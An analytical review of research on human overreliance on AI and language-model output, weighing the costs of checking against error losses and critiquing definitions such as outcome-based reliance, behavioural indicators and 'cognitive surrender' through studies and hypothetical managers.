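Whether the manager should have spent those few minutes checking the revenue figure against the accounts depends on how likely the figure was to be wrong, how much harm an error would have done, and how reliably the check would have caught it. A short calculation can weigh these factors against each other.

### Accepting, checking or doing the work oneself

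Let p be the chance that an output contains a serious error, and L the loss if that error gets through. Accepting the output unchecked has an expected cost of pL. A check costs c and catches an existing error with probability d. Errors that the check misses still cause the loss, so the expected cost of checking is c + p(1 − d)L. Doing the task oneself costs s and carries a probability h of a serious error, so its expected cost is s + hL. The calculation ignores the cost of repairing an error after finding it.

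Suppose the manager measures everything in minutes of work. The language model's figure has a 5% chance of being wrong. Checking it takes 10 minutes and finds 70% of errors. Working out the revenue without the language model takes 30 minutes, and the manager gets it wrong 2% of the time.

| Loss and quality of the check | Accept | Check | Do it oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 200, d = 0.7 | 10 | 13 | 34 |
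| L = 2,000, d = 0.7 | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| L = 2,000, d = 0.2 | 100 | 90 | 70 |

If the figure is for a background note, where an error would waste 200 minutes, accepting it unchecked takes the least time on average. If the board will use it to decide the size of a contract, and an error would waste 2,000 minutes, checking takes the least time on average. But if the manager reads accounts so badly that a check finds only 20% of errors, doing the work from scratch is better.

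With these numbers, the weak check is never the single best choice. All three options total 50 minutes when L is 1,000. Accepting has the lowest total below that value, and doing the work has the lowest total above it. However, someone who checks badly would probably also do the task badly. If the manager's own error rate were 10%, doing the work would total 230 minutes at L = 2,000, and even the weak check would be worthwhile.

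A manager who accepts the figure for the background note has used an automated cue in place of a search, which is automation bias by the definition used so far. Yet accepting was expected to take the least time, so it remains a sensible decision even if this figure turns out to be the one in twenty that is wrong. Calling this behaviour a "bias" therefore adds a criticism that it may not deserve. The criticism is fair when the board will rely on the figure, because accepting it is then expected to take 60 minutes more than checking.

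The calculation also differs from strategy-graded reliance, which compares only the likely accuracy of the person and the AI. The manager is more accurate than the language model, but at L = 200 the difference is worth six minutes and takes 30 minutes of work. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) derive a general version of this result, in which a rational person with full information may follow an AI that is less accurate than they are because the gain from doing better is not worth the effort. They call this overreliance, but it is hard to see what a person who has counted the effort honestly should have done differently.

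One skipped check is weak evidence about whether someone is biased. Researchers can learn more by seeing whether people check more when errors become more serious or checking becomes easier.

### The maze experiments

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) borrowed from behavioural economics the idea that people weigh mental effort against its rewards. They applied it to AI advice and tested it in five experiments with 731 people. In their view, overreliance is a strategic choice, not an inevitable result of how people think.

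Participants saw a maze with four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested which one was right. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot studies. The mazes were easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50). Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

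In the first experiment, with 340 people, those who saw only the suggestion overrelied on it more on medium mazes than on easy ones. The highlighted path reduced overreliance on hard mazes but made no clear difference on easy or medium ones, although the researchers had expected it to help on medium mazes too. These results roughly fit the calculation. Checking a suggestion without the path means solving the maze, which takes a long time when the maze is large. Following the highlighted path is fairly quick, but it saves almost no time on an easy maze.

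In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the highlighted path with written directions, which participants had to trace through the maze. These participants overrelied more than those with the highlighted path, and about as much as those with no explanation. A small third experiment made errors obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. In the fourth, raising the reward for each hard maze from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance. In the fifth, people gave up more of their possible earnings for a highlighted path when the maze was harder, and more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

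The fourth experiment is the best evidence of a strategic choice, because the reward changed only what a right answer was worth. The blue path is weaker evidence because anyone who glances at the maze will notice it, which raises the chance of catching an error even among people who never decided that checking was worthwhile. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge they do not know whether their results extend to high-stakes decisions or to generative tasks, which often have no correct answer.

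### Tests with language models

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested conditions closer to ordinary use. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with a language model's answer to each. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, and some with both or neither. Participants accepted 78.2% of the wrong answers when they had neither. An explanation raised this to 82.8%, while sources without an explanation lowered it to 68.2%.

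A link leads to independent evidence, while an explanation may only give the reader more text to believe. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes this as a difference between cues that make an answer easier to check and cues that make it seem more authoritative. A link can do both. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants said that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, and 189 of the 308 never clicked one.

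Clicking on sources was also a poor check. When the language model was wrong, participants who clicked a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not click. Across all questions with sources, those who clicked took about twice as long (2.11 minutes against 1.08). People chose whether to click, so these figures do not isolate the effect of clicking, but they suggest that many errors survived even when people opened mostly accurate sources. Kim and colleagues paid every participant $3.75, apparently with no penalty for wrong answers, so the decision not to click is weak evidence of what the same people would do if an error mattered.

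In the three experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, 1,372 people answered reasoning puzzles and could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender study finds* reports that people were right about 46% of the time without the assistant, 71% when it was right and 31% when it was wrong. In the first experiment, those who opened the chat followed about 80% of its wrong advice. Paying people for each correct answer and giving them feedback changed their overall performance, but wrong advice still lowered it. Perhaps the payment was too small to justify the effort of checking, but the result fits equally well with many people never having considered checking.

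### Explanations that make checking cheap

The difference between explanations and sources supports Fok and Weld's broader claim that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the AI's answer. An explanation can describe the AI's reasoning faithfully and still fail to do this. For example, an AI might classify a film review as positive and highlight the sentences praising the special effects. Those sentences are a credible reason, but the review goes on to call the film terrible, and a person would have to read all of it to find out. By contrast, if an AI says Einstein was born in Ulm, a person can verify this immediately from a sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia.

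Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from published studies. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and both groups include explanations in the form of written reasoning.

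This approach works less well for long text. A maze has one path to follow, but the supplier report has 40 statements. Even if each had a link that took only a minute to check, checking them all would take 40 minutes. *VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for checking a language model's answers about food science, notes that citations can burden users with extensive reading. Links also cover only what the report contains, so none would lead the manager to the pending lawsuit that the report omits.

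Confirming every statement would not show the manager whether the recommended two-year contract is the best choice either. Fok and Weld describe a similar problem, in which a person has to find the nearest of a maze's three exits. Seeing a path to the suggested exit does not help much, because the person needs to compare it with the paths to the other two. The manager would likewise need to compare the two-year contract with the alternatives.

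Readers can check a text with less effort by looking for contradictions within it, but many people miss or ignore them even in short answers. Kim and colleagues showed participants a wrong answer stating that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. These answers had fewer than 180 words, and Kim and colleagues caution that contradictions may have little effect in long or specialised text.

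AI can do some of the searching for mistakes. Passi and colleagues report that AI-generated critiques helped people find 50% more mistakes in AI-generated summaries. But they also report that explanations meant to help with checking seem convincing to people even when they contain contradictions and made-up information.

The manager does not need to check everything. Two of the report's 40 statements are false, so each has a 5% chance of being false if the manager cannot tell them apart. Suppose the manager would lose 2,000 minutes to an error in any of five financial statements and 200 minutes to an error in any of the other 35. Accepting the whole report then has an expected loss of 850 minutes. With the ten-minute check from the first table, the expected time lost, including the checks, is 655 minutes if the manager checks every statement and 550 if the manager checks only the five financial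 statements.

This works because the manager can recognise the statements that matter most. It would help just as much to recognise the ones most likely to be wrong. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) analyses a quick automatic check that scores each answer. The best policy is to accept answers with high scores, reject those with low scores and use a more demanding check for the rest. The analysis assumes that the scores are calibrated, so that 90% of answers scored 0.9 are right. The scores must also differ between answers. If 38 of the 40 statements were right, a score of 0.95 for every statement would be calibrated, but the manager could not use it to choose which ones to check. Many tools give the reviewer no score at all, which leaves "nothing to triage on" (*The Checking Problem*, 2026).

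### How often people check, and why

Some surveys suggest that a lot of output goes unchecked. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites two. In a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees relied on output without checking its accuracy. In an EY survey, fewer than a third of users regularly checked. People who check selectively also rely on some output unchecked, so these figures do not show that most people never check.

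When people explain how far they trust a language model, they give reasons that resemble the terms of the calculation. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and 11% said they consciously adjusted their trust to the situation. One participant trusted the information completely when a mistake was acceptable, but only 70–80% when it had to be correct. Another relied on ChatGPT for everyday questions and purchases, but would never trust it on important questions in unfamiliar subjects. The survey included an example of a false answer, which may have encouraged participants to describe themselves as careful.

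People who have met errors also seem to check more. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Of those who had met unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they checked output, compared with 80.8% of the others. Bad answers may have led them to expect errors and check more, or they may have found more errors because they were already checking. Oyemike and colleagues point out that expensive mobile data and scarce local reference sources make checking harder in such settings, so it may be hardest for the users with the most reason to do it.

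Some people avoid the work of checking by not using the language model. In the interviews for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), 22 participants had stopped using it for some tasks but not others. Other people ask someone else to check. In *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about using AI for legal problems, about 30 posts (19.6%) asked other users to evaluate the AI's answer. This is weak evidence of how many people check legal answers in general, because someone who accepted an answer without question would have had less reason to post.

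Almost all of this evidence is self-reported. It suggests that people consider stakes and effort when asked about checking, but it is weaker evidence that they do so while reading an answer.

### Unknown error rates and fluent text

The manager will not know that p is 0.05, but only needs to judge whether p is greater than c/(dL). Above that threshold, the ten-minute check loses less time on average than accepting the output unchecked. The threshold is about 0.7% when an error would mean a loss of 2,000 minutes and about 7% when it would mean a loss of 200. For the board's figure, the manager should check unless there is good reason to think that the language model almost never gets revenues wrong.

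It takes work to acquire good reason to trust unchecked output. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a formula for how many outputs a person must check, and find correct, before trusting the rest. By that formula, the manager would need to see about 420 correct figures in a row to be 95% confident that p is below 0.7%, and 41 to be equally confident that it is below 7%. If p is 5%, the manager would see 41 correct figures in a row only about 12% of the time, so showing that p is below 7% would usually take a larger sample. The checks would also have to catch every error and cover the same kind of task as the unchecked output.

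Lijo also concludes that if people choose how long to check, they check less as the language model improves, and the proportion of finished outputs that still contain an error stays about the same. The improvement saves time instead of preventing errors, until the model is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile.

A more serious difficulty is that the text itself can mislead people about p. Passi and colleagues note that users often treat fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, consulting the assistant raised people's confidence even when the assistant was wrong. A manager who thinks p is 0.5% when it is really 5% will accept the board's figure without checking it, because accepting seems to lose 10 minutes on average and checking about 13. At 5%, accepting actually loses an average of 100 minutes and checking 40.

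This manager may still be weighing costs and benefits, but with a false belief about p. If so, the remedy is better information. But if researchers can assume whatever belief fits the behaviour, they can explain any skipped check afterwards without being able to predict which checks people will skip. To test the explanation, they need to measure people's beliefs separately or control them in an experiment.

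Lijo ran such an experiment on AI reviewers rather than people. When the reviewer was told an error rate ten times lower than the true one, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. People may also respond to such information. With one way of displaying a language model's uncertainty, participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) consulted outside sources less when the model was right than when it was wrong.

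### When other people bear the loss

Suppose a wrong revenue figure would create 2,000 minutes of work for the company but only 200 for the manager. Accepting the figure unchecked is then the manager's best option, although checking would be best for the company. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this conflict mathematically and shows that workers who rationally pursue their own interests can delegate too much and check too little for the institution's good, with "no behavioral biases" involved. A small difference in workers' ability to detect errors can also determine whether they check at all.

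Group work also divides the loss from an error among several people. In *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026), 12.2% of students reported not checking a language model's output on individual assignments, compared with 32.6% on team assignments. (Another comparison in the paper implies about 7% for individual work, but the rise is large either way.) Each student may have cared less about a shared mark or expected a teammate to check. However, the team figure was 61.4% on the first project and then fell, so part of the rise may have come from confusion when students first began working together.

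The calculation can include everyone's losses, and for a moral judgment it should. A doctor who skips a check because only the patient would suffer has saved effort but acted unreasonably. But this is a conflict of interest, and calling it a bias suggests the wrong remedy, because teaching workers about cognitive errors will not help much if they have made none.

Changing people's incentives might help, but it can reduce their reliance on AI without improving their decisions much. Holstein and colleagues asked 180 people to classify distorted images with AI suggestions. A bonus for each correct answer that participants worked out themselves cut their acceptance of the suggestions from 50.5% to 13.0%, but their accuracy fell slightly, from 64.3% to 63.2%. Some admitted that they chose to "solve" images just to collect the bonus, even when they agreed with the AI. Offering the bonus only when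 the AI was less confident cut acceptance to 19.9% and raised accuracy to 65.3%.

### One skipped check and a habit of skipping

When an error would waste 200 minutes, accepting 100 figures unchecked wastes 1,000 minutes on average, while checking them all takes 1,300. Skipping checks does not become unreasonable just because someone does it repeatedly. The habit is worse than the individual decisions only if each skipped check makes later decisions worse or hides information about them.

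A manager who stops reading accounts may lose the skill. If the chance of catching an error falls from 70% to 20%, the best option for an important figure comes to 70 minutes instead of 40, a loss the earlier calculations left out. The manager also stops getting evidence about p, and may not notice when the language model starts to make more mistakes, for instance because suppliers have begun to send scanned accounts. If the model makes the same mistake in every report, such as giving the revenue of a supplier's parent company, the manager's company may discover a hundred errors at once, after basing decisions on all of them.

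The calculation can account for this if it treats a check as practice and a source of information, as well as a way to catch one error. On low-stakes figures, each check adds only three minutes compared with accepting, so checking one in twenty would add three minutes for every twenty figures. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm takes the same precaution by sending a small random share of the answers it would otherwise accept to the more demanding check. It adjusts its acceptance threshold only after getting a result from that check. A manager who accepts every low-stakes figure never gets such results, even if each decision to accept was reasonable.

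## New definitions of overreliance for language models

To weigh the effort of checking a language model's answer against the harm from an error, researchers need to know how often the model gets that kind of task wrong and how much a mistake would harm the user. They usually know neither when they watch someone use a model. Recent proposals therefore define overreliance through things that are easier to observe: the result the user gets, what the user does with the mouse and keyboard, or whether the user's accuracy rises and falls with the model's.

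Three hypothetical managers illustrate the differences. Each wants a supplier that will deliver on time for a year, and each contract is large enough to justify an hour of checking.

Anna asks a language model to compare three suppliers. She checks the figures against the suppliers' accounts, searches court records for lawsuits, and signs with the supplier the model ranked first. Four months later, a flood closes the supplier's only factory, and deliveries stop.

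Ben asks for the same kind of comparison and orders from the top-ranked supplier without reading the rest. Everything arrives on time.

Carla asks a language model for a ten-paragraph proposal to the board. She checks and rewrites the first five paragraphs but sends the other five without reading them. One of those gives the delivery cost as £20,000 when it should be £50,000.

A good definition of overreliance should cover what Ben did, exclude what Anna did, and apply to half of what Carla did.

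### Reliance judged by its outcome

In a May 2026 revision of their paper, Ibrahim and colleagues give three reasons why older measures of reliance fail with language models. First, people use these models in conversation, so there is often no single moment when they accept or reject advice. Carla might discard every sentence of a first draft and still keep its assumption that price matters more than punctuality. Second, the output is complex text. A model asked to choose between two options may give arguments for both, and if a user finds the case for one convincing but picks the other, it is unclear whether they relied on the model. Third, people use the same model for many purposes, and success means something different in each.

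Conversation and complex text make reliance hard to detect. People also use language models for so many purposes that even a researcher who knew exactly what a user had adopted might not be able to tell whether that was a mistake.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose detecting reliance by measuring how much of the model's output users keep, for each component of the output and each turn of the conversation. One measure is edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the model's draft into the user's final text, adjusted for length. Other measures compare the meaning of sentences and paragraphs, or track whether an early suggestion shapes later decisions in the same conversation.

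Edit distance suits Carla's case because a comparison by paragraph would show that she rewrote five paragraphs and left five alone. But it measures reliance, not overreliance. Suppose David received the same draft and changed only the delivery cost. His edit distance would be close to zero and Carla's would be much larger, but only his proposal would give the right cost.

Ibrahim and colleagues judge reliance by its outcome. They define appropriate reliance as "relying on the LLM [large language model] and achieving the desired outcome". Overreliance is relying on the model and not achieving that outcome. Underreliance is not relying on the model and failing, when only relying on it would have succeeded. The desired outcome may be a correct fact, a working program or, for personal advice, the user's well-being. Researchers may have to wait days or weeks to observe it.

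By this standard, Anna overrelied and Ben relied appropriately, which is the wrong way round. Judging reliance by its outcome has this fault even when the outcome is only whether a single answer was right. Including everything that follows makes the fault worse, because floods, competitors and colleagues all have time to affect the result. The advice to wait is reasonable, since nobody can judge a plan on the day it is made, but waiting can also lead to Anna's careful decision being classed as overreliance. The verdict on Carla depends on what she wanted. If she wanted punctual delivery, the false cost may not affect the verdict.

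The definition is also lopsided because it considers what would have happened otherwise only when someone does without the model. Imagine 500 people who each use a model to polish an application for the same job. One gets the job, and the other 499 have overrelied under this definition. Ibrahim and colleagues could fix this by adding that the person would have succeeded without the model. Nearly all the applicants would then no longer count as overrelying, but Anna still would if the supplier she would have chosen alone had stayed open.

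Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend recording whether people click on sources and ask follow-up questions, which gives them a way to identify Ben's overreliance. They note that little checking combined with heavy reliance may signal overreliance even when the usual measures show no problem. This is sensible, but it means judging Ben by his conduct, which their outcome-based definition leaves out.

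Outcomes are more useful for judging a tool across many people. If a company gave the model to 500 randomly chosen managers and withheld it from 500 others, floods would hit both groups about equally. A difference in late deliveries would then show whether the model helped, but not which managers had relied on it too much.

### Counting incidents of overreliance

Ibrahim and colleagues themselves use a standard based on conduct when they count real cases. They took 1,339 incidents from 2015 to 2025 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. Three language models classified each incident, based on its title and description, by whether people had relied on an AI system of any kind "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation". Ibrahim and colleagues counted only the 147 incidents (11%) that all three models flagged.

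One of the researchers then labelled 100 of the incidents without seeing the models' labels, and the two sets of labels matched for 78. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.53, a moderate level. The researcher disagreed with about 30% of the models' overreliance labels, and the models missed about 30% of the incidents that the researcher labelled as overreliance.

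These error rates imply that 11 of the 63 incidents the models labelled negative did involve overreliance. If the same rate held for the rest of the database, the models would have missed about 200 cases, and the true total would be around 310, more than twice the published count. This estimate is rough because the published figures do not fit the described method. Half of the 100 incidents were supposed to be ones the models had labelled as overreliance, but the scores imply that only 37 were. Ibrahim and colleagues use the labels only to describe trends, and accept that stronger claims would need more raters and a larger check.

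No version of this count could give a rate of overreliance, because the database leaves out cases where nothing went wrong. It would not include Ben, or the many people who checked and avoided an error.

### Overdependence

Anna, Ben and Carla each made one decision, whereas overdependence builds up over time. Ibrahim and colleagues use this separate term for "a pattern of substituting algorithmic processes for personal judgment, learning, and autonomy". Overdependence can occur without overreliance. A trainee who lets an accurate model write every supplier contract for two years may never accept a mistake, but still be unable to write a contract alone. A lawyer with 30 years' experience who files one citation that a model invented has overrelied on the model without depending on it for anything.

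People have always lost skills to tools, but Ibrahim and colleagues argue that losing them to language models is different from becoming slower at mental arithmetic, which few people regret. A calculator is very reliable and replaces one narrow skill, usually with little at stake. Language models are not yet reliable across everything people use them for, and they can replace several connected skills at once, including the critical thinking needed to judge an answer. The argument about reliability will weaken as models improve, but the loss of critical thinking will still matter, because someone who can no longer judge answers cannot tell whether the model has improved.

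Researchers need to measure overdependence separately from joint performance. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that a person and a system perform better together while the person's unaided ability declines. Their joint work would not reveal the decline, so researchers have to test people without the model, ideally both before they start using it and some time afterwards.

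*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a loss of this kind among students who used generative AI for mathematics. They spent less time on problems and retained less knowledge. The paper contrasts this with calculators, spreadsheets and search engines, which made people more efficient without the same decline. If a student's answers were all correct at the time, an outcome measure taken that day would not have shown this loss.

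### Watching how people work

Another approach is to look for overreliance as it happens. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that measures based on final results cannot distinguish "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance", which is the difference between Anna and Ben.

The researchers recruited 77 people from two universities and gave them three kinds of task with an assistant built on GPT-4. Participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes for each task. The researchers had instructed the model to give a wrong ranking, alter 11 facts from the article and include 20 false details about Copenhagen, such as wrong admission prices. They had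 also told it to defend the ranking and the altered facts if a participant objected.

A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. Liu and colleagues cut these records into overlapping segments of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar segments. They then looked for groups of segments that came mainly from people with high or low overreliance scores.

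In trip planning, people with high scores copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People with low scores did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the pasted text. In the ranking task, high scorers switched back to the model for each item, whereas low scorers read its answer and then ranked the items themselves. When summarising the article, high scorers scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text, while low scorers placed the cursor precisely and changed words. Low scorers in the summary and trip tasks also tended to read the instructions closely first.

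A fifth pattern, the most surprising, appeared in the ranking task. Nine people with high scores paused for a long time and then typed and retyped questions to the model. Some had noticed that something was wrong. One reported discussing a disagreement with the model until "it convinced me". A measure that counted follow-up questions would have classed these people as careful, even though they were questioning the same model that had made the error.

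Liu and colleagues describe behaviour in detail, but they still define overreliance by an outcome, the acceptance of incorrect recommendations. In the summary and trip tasks, they score it by the share of planted errors left in the participant's final text. The behaviours are therefore correlates of that outcome rather than a separate standard. Planting errors makes the outcome a fairer guide, because every participant faces the same errors and nobody can be lucky like Ben. That advantage disappears outside an experiment. If Ben's comparison happened to contain no errors, he would have none to retain and would get the lowest possible overreliance score.

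The ranking task can also miss overreliance because its score compares how well a person ranked items with the model and without it. Someone whose own ranking was already as bad as the planted one could copy the model's entire answer and still score as showing no overreliance.

Even without the score, Ben's actions would resemble those of the high scorers, while Anna's visits to accounts and court records would look very different. Carla's behaviour would be accurately described as minutes of precise editing followed by a large untouched block. But Liu and colleagues gave every segment the participant's overall score for the task, so their analysis cannot show that participants removed errors during the careful minutes and let them through during the others.

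The evidence is also thin. The software found 154 groups of segments, of which 54 passed the researchers' tests for consistency and 18 had clearly high or low scores. Most of the patterns come from a single task, and the group of high scorers who kept switching back to the model had only seven people. Participants were also told to use the model and take the work seriously, or risk lower pay, so a person who pasted quickly may have been short of time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure, low motivation and lack of expertise could produce the same behaviour, and that they have too little data to build a system that predicts overreliance.

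They nevertheless suggest how software might respond to each pattern. Some suggestions, such as highlighting names and numbers in pasted text to show the user what to check, would do little harm if the software misclassified the user. Others, such as limiting scrolling speed, would slow down someone who had already checked the text in another window.

### Cognitive surrender

In their January 2026 preprint, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School define cognitive surrender as "adopting AI outputs with minimal scrutiny", so that the output overrides a person's own intuition and deliberation. Psychologists often call fast intuition System 1 and slow deliberation System 2, and Shaw and Nave add AI as System 3. They contrast surrender with cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates a limited task, such as doing a sum on a calculator, but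 keeps control of the reasoning.

This definition works well for the managers. Anna did not surrender, Ben did, and Carla surrendered on five of ten paragraphs. But surrender is difficult to measure.

Their three experiments used an assistant secretly set to give right or wrong answers. In total, 1,372 people, including a small extra group online, gave 9,593 answers. Each person had seven puzzles, all with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with an assistant could open a chat with ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, whenever they liked. When set to be wrong, it gave the tempting answer. It added a short explanation to both right and wrong answers.

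In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 238 people had the assistant and 121 did not. Those who had it opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the assistant solved 46% of the puzzles. Accuracy among people who had it was 25 percentage points higher than this when the assistant was right and about 14 points lower when it was wrong (15 in the abstract), including puzzles on which they did not open the chat. People with the assistant were also more confident (77.0% against 65.3%), even though it was wrong about half the time.

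The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants 30 seconds for each puzzle. When the assistant was unavailable, accuracy was 32.6% with the time limit and 46.9% with no limit. Shaw and Nave had expected time pressure to make people rely on the assistant more, but participants with the limit opened the chat slightly less often than those with no limit (49.9% of the time against 53.9%) and followed the assistant's wrong answers about as often (72.3% against 74.6%). Research on older systems is also mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on automation more when short of time and another in which they relied on it less.

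In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so general suspicion does not explain the difference. But among people who used the chat at least twice, those with payment and feedback still solved 84.8% of the puzzles when the assistant was right and 40.6% when it was wrong.

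### Accuracy that follows the assistant's

Shaw and Nave say the "behavioral signature" of cognitive surrender is that people are more accurate when the assistant is right than when it is wrong. But sensible advice-taking produces the same gap. Participants did not know that the researchers had rigged the assistant, and many had good reason to think ChatGPT would beat their own accuracy of 46% on short puzzles.

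A person who reasoned exactly that way might consult the assistant on 53% of the puzzles, follow it every time and solve the rest alone. They would get about 75% right when the assistant was right and 22% when it was wrong. This 53-point gap is wider than the gap of about 40 points in the first experiment, even though the person would have made no mistake if graded by strategy.

The gap can also widen while people's results improve. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave the right advice 75% of the time. Participants rejected about 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they distinguished between the two only weakly. If they had followed both kinds 10 points more often, the gap would have grown by 20 points, yet their overall accuracy would have risen from about 64% to 69%. The experiment's conditions did differ in roughly this way, since they changed how often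 people followed the AI but hardly changed how well people told good advice from bad.

Shaw and Nave accept part of this. They write that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically better system may even be optimal. Shaw told PsyPost that the key issue is "calibration", meaning whether people know when AI is helping them think and when it is thinking for them. Because surrender is not always a mistake, it cannot serve as a definition of overreliance. It describes how someone reached an answer, and judging whether they were wrong to rely on AI requires a separate standard.

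Shaw and Nave try to separate surrender from offloading by looking at puzzles on which participants opened the chat and the assistant gave a wrong answer. In 73.2% of these cases, the participant gave the assistant's answer, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrender. In 19.7%, the participant rejected it and solved the puzzle, which they counted as offloading. In the other 7.1%, the participant rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong.

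This method classifies people by their answers, without observing how carefully they scrutinized the assistant's answer. If someone spends five minutes on the assistant's explanation and finds it convincing, the method counts that person as having surrendered. If someone rejects the answer and works out the right one, the method counts that person as having "offloaded", even though they did the work themselves. The method also cannot classify anyone when the assistant is right, so it misses Ben even though he fits the definition.

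The same scoring complicates the finding on time pressure. In the combined data, a time limit increased surrender relative to offloading. But the share of cases counted as offloading fell by about 12 percentage points, and about 8 of those points shifted to cases in which people rejected the wrong answer and then failed to solve the puzzle. These people ran out of time or made a mistake of their own, so their failures were not surrender.

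The third experiment is better evidence of too little scrutiny. People with payment and feedback solved 64.2% of puzzles without the assistant, so they would have done worse by always following an assistant that was wrong half the time. Feedback gave them a chance to learn this, but they still accepted 57.7% of its wrong answers when they consulted it. However, a sensible person might need more than seven puzzles to learn how unreliable the assistant was. Shaw and Nave also introduced payment and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which made people more careful.

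### What cognitive surrender adds to automation bias

Shaw and Nave argue that automation bias concerns specific errors of omission or commission, whereas surrender is "a broader disposition of epistemic dependence", in which people stop deliberating. This fairly describes how researchers have counted automation bias, but it leaves out part of the concept, the mental shortcut behind those errors. Ben took that shortcut, and both terms fit him equally well.

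Researchers already use the two names for much the same behaviour. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares members of the US Military Academy with the general public on an aircraft identification task. It counts people as showing automation bias if they changed their answer to match an AI's wrong one, which happened at rates of 9.0% and 3.9% in the two samples. Unlike Shaw and Nave's participants, these people answered before seeing the AI's answer, so the experiment shows when the AI changed someone's mind. These rates are not comparable with the 79.8% in the first puzzle experiment because the tasks and the ways of counting differ.

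Gizmodo's *Cognitive Surrender Is a New and Useful Term* also questions how new the idea is. It finds the term useful but remarks that the behaviour looks like older forms of mental laziness, and it notes that the theologian Peter Berger used the phrase in a religious sense in the 1990s.

The idea does go beyond automation bias, as researchers have usually studied it, in two ways. The first is the kind of work people give up. A pilot who follows a false alarm has failed to check other instruments. The bat-and-ball puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it, so a person who relies on a model's answer skips the reasoning instead. Much use of language models is similar, such as asking whether an argument makes sense.

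The other is the suggestion that people may come to believe the AI's reasoning is their own. If true, this would matter, because people don't think to check a source they have forgotten using. The higher confidence in the experiments does not establish it, since people are confident in a calculator's answers without believing they did the sum themselves. Researchers could test it directly by asking participants a week later which answers they had worked out themselves, and comparing their replies with the chat records.

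Surrender is also narrower than automation bias because it doesn't easily cover omission errors. If the comparison Ben received had left out a supplier's pending lawsuit, his failure to find out about it would be an omission error. It would not fit well as a surrender, because there would have been no statement about the lawsuit for him to adopt.

People do not adopt AI answers at such high rates in every setting. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help abandoned a right answer for wrong advice only 1.7% of the time. They missed 3.9% of the chances to adopt correct help, so excessive caution was the more common error. But when one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct help 64.5% of the time. The idea of surrender does not describe this error, because these teams had reached the answer themselves and then relied on an AI's agreement.

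The term "surrender" is getting broader as other researchers adopt it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) stays close to the original meaning, applying it when output "supersedes rather than supports" a person's judgment. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* uses it to explain the mathematics students' lost knowledge, and describes the pattern as surrender at the scale of a population. But study time and retained knowledge do not measure how closely a student examined any answer. "Overdependence" is a more accurate term for that loss, and leaves "surrender" for the single decision that Shaw and Nave defined.

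| Definition | What researchers need to measure it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
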